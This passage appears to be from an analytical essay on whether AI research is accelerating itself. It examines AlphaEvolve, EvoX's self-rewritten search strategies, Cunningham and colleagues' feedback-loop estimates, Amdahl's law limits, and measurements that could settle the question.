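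Google could use the saved time to train a slightly larger model, which could make later searches more productive. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that 1% more training compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Even if a full point made searches 15% more productive, the extra 0.065 points would make them only about 1% more productive. The white paper's test with a smaller model supports the idea that better models make searches more productive, but it can't show by how much.

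In the earlier example of a 50-person team, ten searches a year freed about 7% of the engineers' time, so one search frees about 0.7%.

Google has not published a measured benefit from AlphaEvolve's circuit designs, and even a large one would arrive slowly because a new chip might take three years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, algorithms would be 27 times as efficient by then.

A search may need thousands of attempts to find a good program. If Google trained the next Gemini on the successful attempts, the new model might write programs of that quality in far fewer tries, and a search that used it could start from better programs. Novikov and colleagues call this "a natural next step" and expect it to improve the next AlphaEvolve as well.

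Other researchers have tried versions of this idea. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists SOAR, which alternates between searching and retraining the model, and ThetaEvolve, which improves the model with reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues thought in 2025 that such methods needed more investigation at AlphaEvolve's scale. The number of problems with good evaluators limits the supply of training examples, and a model that gets better at those problems may not improve at others.

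If the saving went into a larger model, the quantified paths through the search would add up to an f of about 0.06 over five years, turning the original 1% into about 1.06%. If the searches found ten such savings a year, f would be about 0.6 and the total 2.5%. Google may well have made more gains than it has published, so the number of savings found each year is the most important unknown in this estimate. But Amdahl's law makes it unlikely that ten savings a year would stay equally easy to find.

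### Searchers that rewrite their own search

A search system can also improve itself directly. AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve evolve some of their own prompts, which Assumpção and colleagues describe as applying evolution to "the search process itself". EvoX goes further and rewrites its search strategy, the rules that determine which earlier programs the model sees and what kind of change it is asked to make.

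EvoX's first strategy is to choose earlier programs at random. After a fixed number of attempts, usually a tenth of the budget, it checks how much the best score has improved. If progress has stalled, a language model writes a new strategy, using a record of how earlier strategies performed and a summary of the current programs. EvoX checks that the new strategy runs, then continues with it and keeps all the programs found so far.

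Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on 196 tasks, giving each system 100 attempts, and EvoX did best on most of them. On ten programming contests, where every system began with the same strong program, EvoX raised the average rating from 1,875 to 1,958, while ShinkaEvolve reached 1,915. On a task that involved placing points in a triangle, EvoX passed a score of 0.031 for less than $1 in language model calls, compared with $7.60 for ShinkaEvolve and $15.40 for OpenEvolve. GEPA also passed that score for less than $1 but stopped at 0.0323, while EvoX reached 0.0339.

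Improvement slowed within a run. In the example that Liu and colleagues describe in most detail, the system had to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal. A version with a fixed strategy improved from 0.499 to 0.530 and then got stuck. EvoX made three large gains after changing its strategy:

| Attempt | Gain in score | As a fraction of the previous gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 48 | 0.119 | |
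| About 70 | 0.056 | 0.47 |
| About 96 | 0.022 | 0.39 |

These fractions don't measure f, because the later gains might have happened without the earlier ones. But if earlier improvements helped produce later ones, we would expect the gains to grow or at least hold steady. Even EvoX's formula for scoring a strategy gives more credit for progress from a high starting score, because gains there are usually harder to make.

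The choice of language model sometimes mattered more than the self-written strategy. On the triangle problem, Liu and colleagues report that EvoX averaged 0.0316 with OpenAI's GPT-5, slightly below ShinkaEvolve's 0.0319. With Google's newer Gemini 3.0 Pro, both averages rose by far more than the gap between the systems, to 0.0359 for EvoX and 0.0351 for ShinkaEvolve. On the signal problem, however, GEPA did worse with Gemini than with GPT-5, while EvoX did better.

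EvoX also starts again from the random strategy on every task, so what it learns about searching on one task does not carry over to the next. The model stays the same throughout. A stronger test of compounding would keep the best strategies, use them to design the next generation of EvoX, and check whether each generation improved by more than the last.

### The case that feedback is still too weak

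Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research as a whole, with AI helping in any way, could accelerate by itself. They find that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although they appear to be getting stronger. The result comes from multiplying three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency.
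- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch index by 0.065 points.
- The effect of capability on research is the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index.

The product is greater than 1 only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 = 0.154). Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

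In the simple model, f is 6.5 × ln 4 / 16, or about 0.56, so a first gain of 1% would eventually grow to about 2.3%.

The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, and people do only part of the work of research, so speeding them up speeds up research as a whole by less. The figure also comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score the researchers used. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

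The answer also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain each year, but they list estimates from other studies that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on what the studies count. The table shows the answer for different rates of algorithmic progress, with growth in research effort held at threefold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | f if AI makes researchers 1.4 times as productive | f if 2 times | f if 4 times |
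|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

One combination passes the threshold, but it relies on the highest estimate of progress and a productivity figure that is probably too high. It also assumes that research effort grew no faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may have grown faster than that, which would lower f.

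Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, f would already be about 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It is fair to read their evidence as showing that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is too uncertain to be very reassuring.

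### The case that it has begun

People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun often mean something weaker than self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, it applies to almost every invention. AlphaEvolve meets that definition, but it clearly does not meet the much stricter one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

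The strongest evidence for more than the weak version of compounding comes from AI agents that do research. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI's growing internal use of coding models suggests that its researchers find them increasingly valuable. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

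These facts show that AI does more of the work, which is necessary but not sufficient for strong feedback. Cunningham and colleagues write that progress can also slow because compute for experiments is short, ideas become harder to find or good data is lacking. They add that political opposition could slow it too, since local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

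Burtsev's model supports a more cautious version of the optimists' view. Amplification is slow just above the threshold, so a system can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold if a company spends enough. Neither side can therefore use the speed of progress to settle whether a system has crossed it.

### How much of this is about evaluator-driven search

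Very little of the evidence on either side concerns systems like AlphaEvolve. The engineers' productivity figures, the test of research decisions and OpenAI's use of compute all concern general agents, which write ordinary code, read results and help choose experiments. If these agents pushed f above 1, AlphaEvolve might benefit without having caused the increase.

Based on their models, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little compute, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, such as designing a new architecture. Progress would then come in temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that part's compute tenfold reduces the total from 100 to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold cut reduces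 the total to 50.5, a further gain of only 9%. This is Amdahl's law again, and it applies to evaluator-driven search because such a search improves only the part it can test.

The most relevant measurement is from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It also proposes measuring an AI agent by its "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are more cost-effective than the agent. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best agents had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, while people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

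At those prices, the agents were the better choice only up to a budget of about what a person would need to make one or two further improvements. They could find the cheap gains, and after that people did better, which is what a short spurt would look like. But METR tested only older models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder notes that later ones might do much better. Cunningham also led the METR study, so it is not a fully independent check on his economic model.

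The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's training-code test, which resembles this kind of search. Newer models did far better on it, though the starting point was easy to improve on.

### Measurements that could settle it

Google could measure fairly cheaply how much a better model improves the search. It could rerun the search on ten old targets with Gemini 2.0 and each later version, keeping the evaluator, starting program and budget the same. If the later models found only slightly larger gains, that would suggest better models do little to improve the search. Each search would have to be repeated several times because luck affects the results so much. The targets would also need to be ones whose solutions are unpublished, since a newer model may have seen AlphaEvolve's published solutions during training. The scheduling formula, for instance, has been public since May 2025.

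Freed resources are harder to study. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would show whether managers expect extra compute to help without more researchers.

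A company could also publish the date and size of every deployed gain, along with the engineer time and compute it took to find. If the gains compound, the gain per unit of effort would rise instead of staying roughly constant, although the rise could be hidden if the problems also get harder. The record would therefore have to include failed searches, and some targets that engineers work on without AI, to show how quickly ordinary improvements are getting harder.
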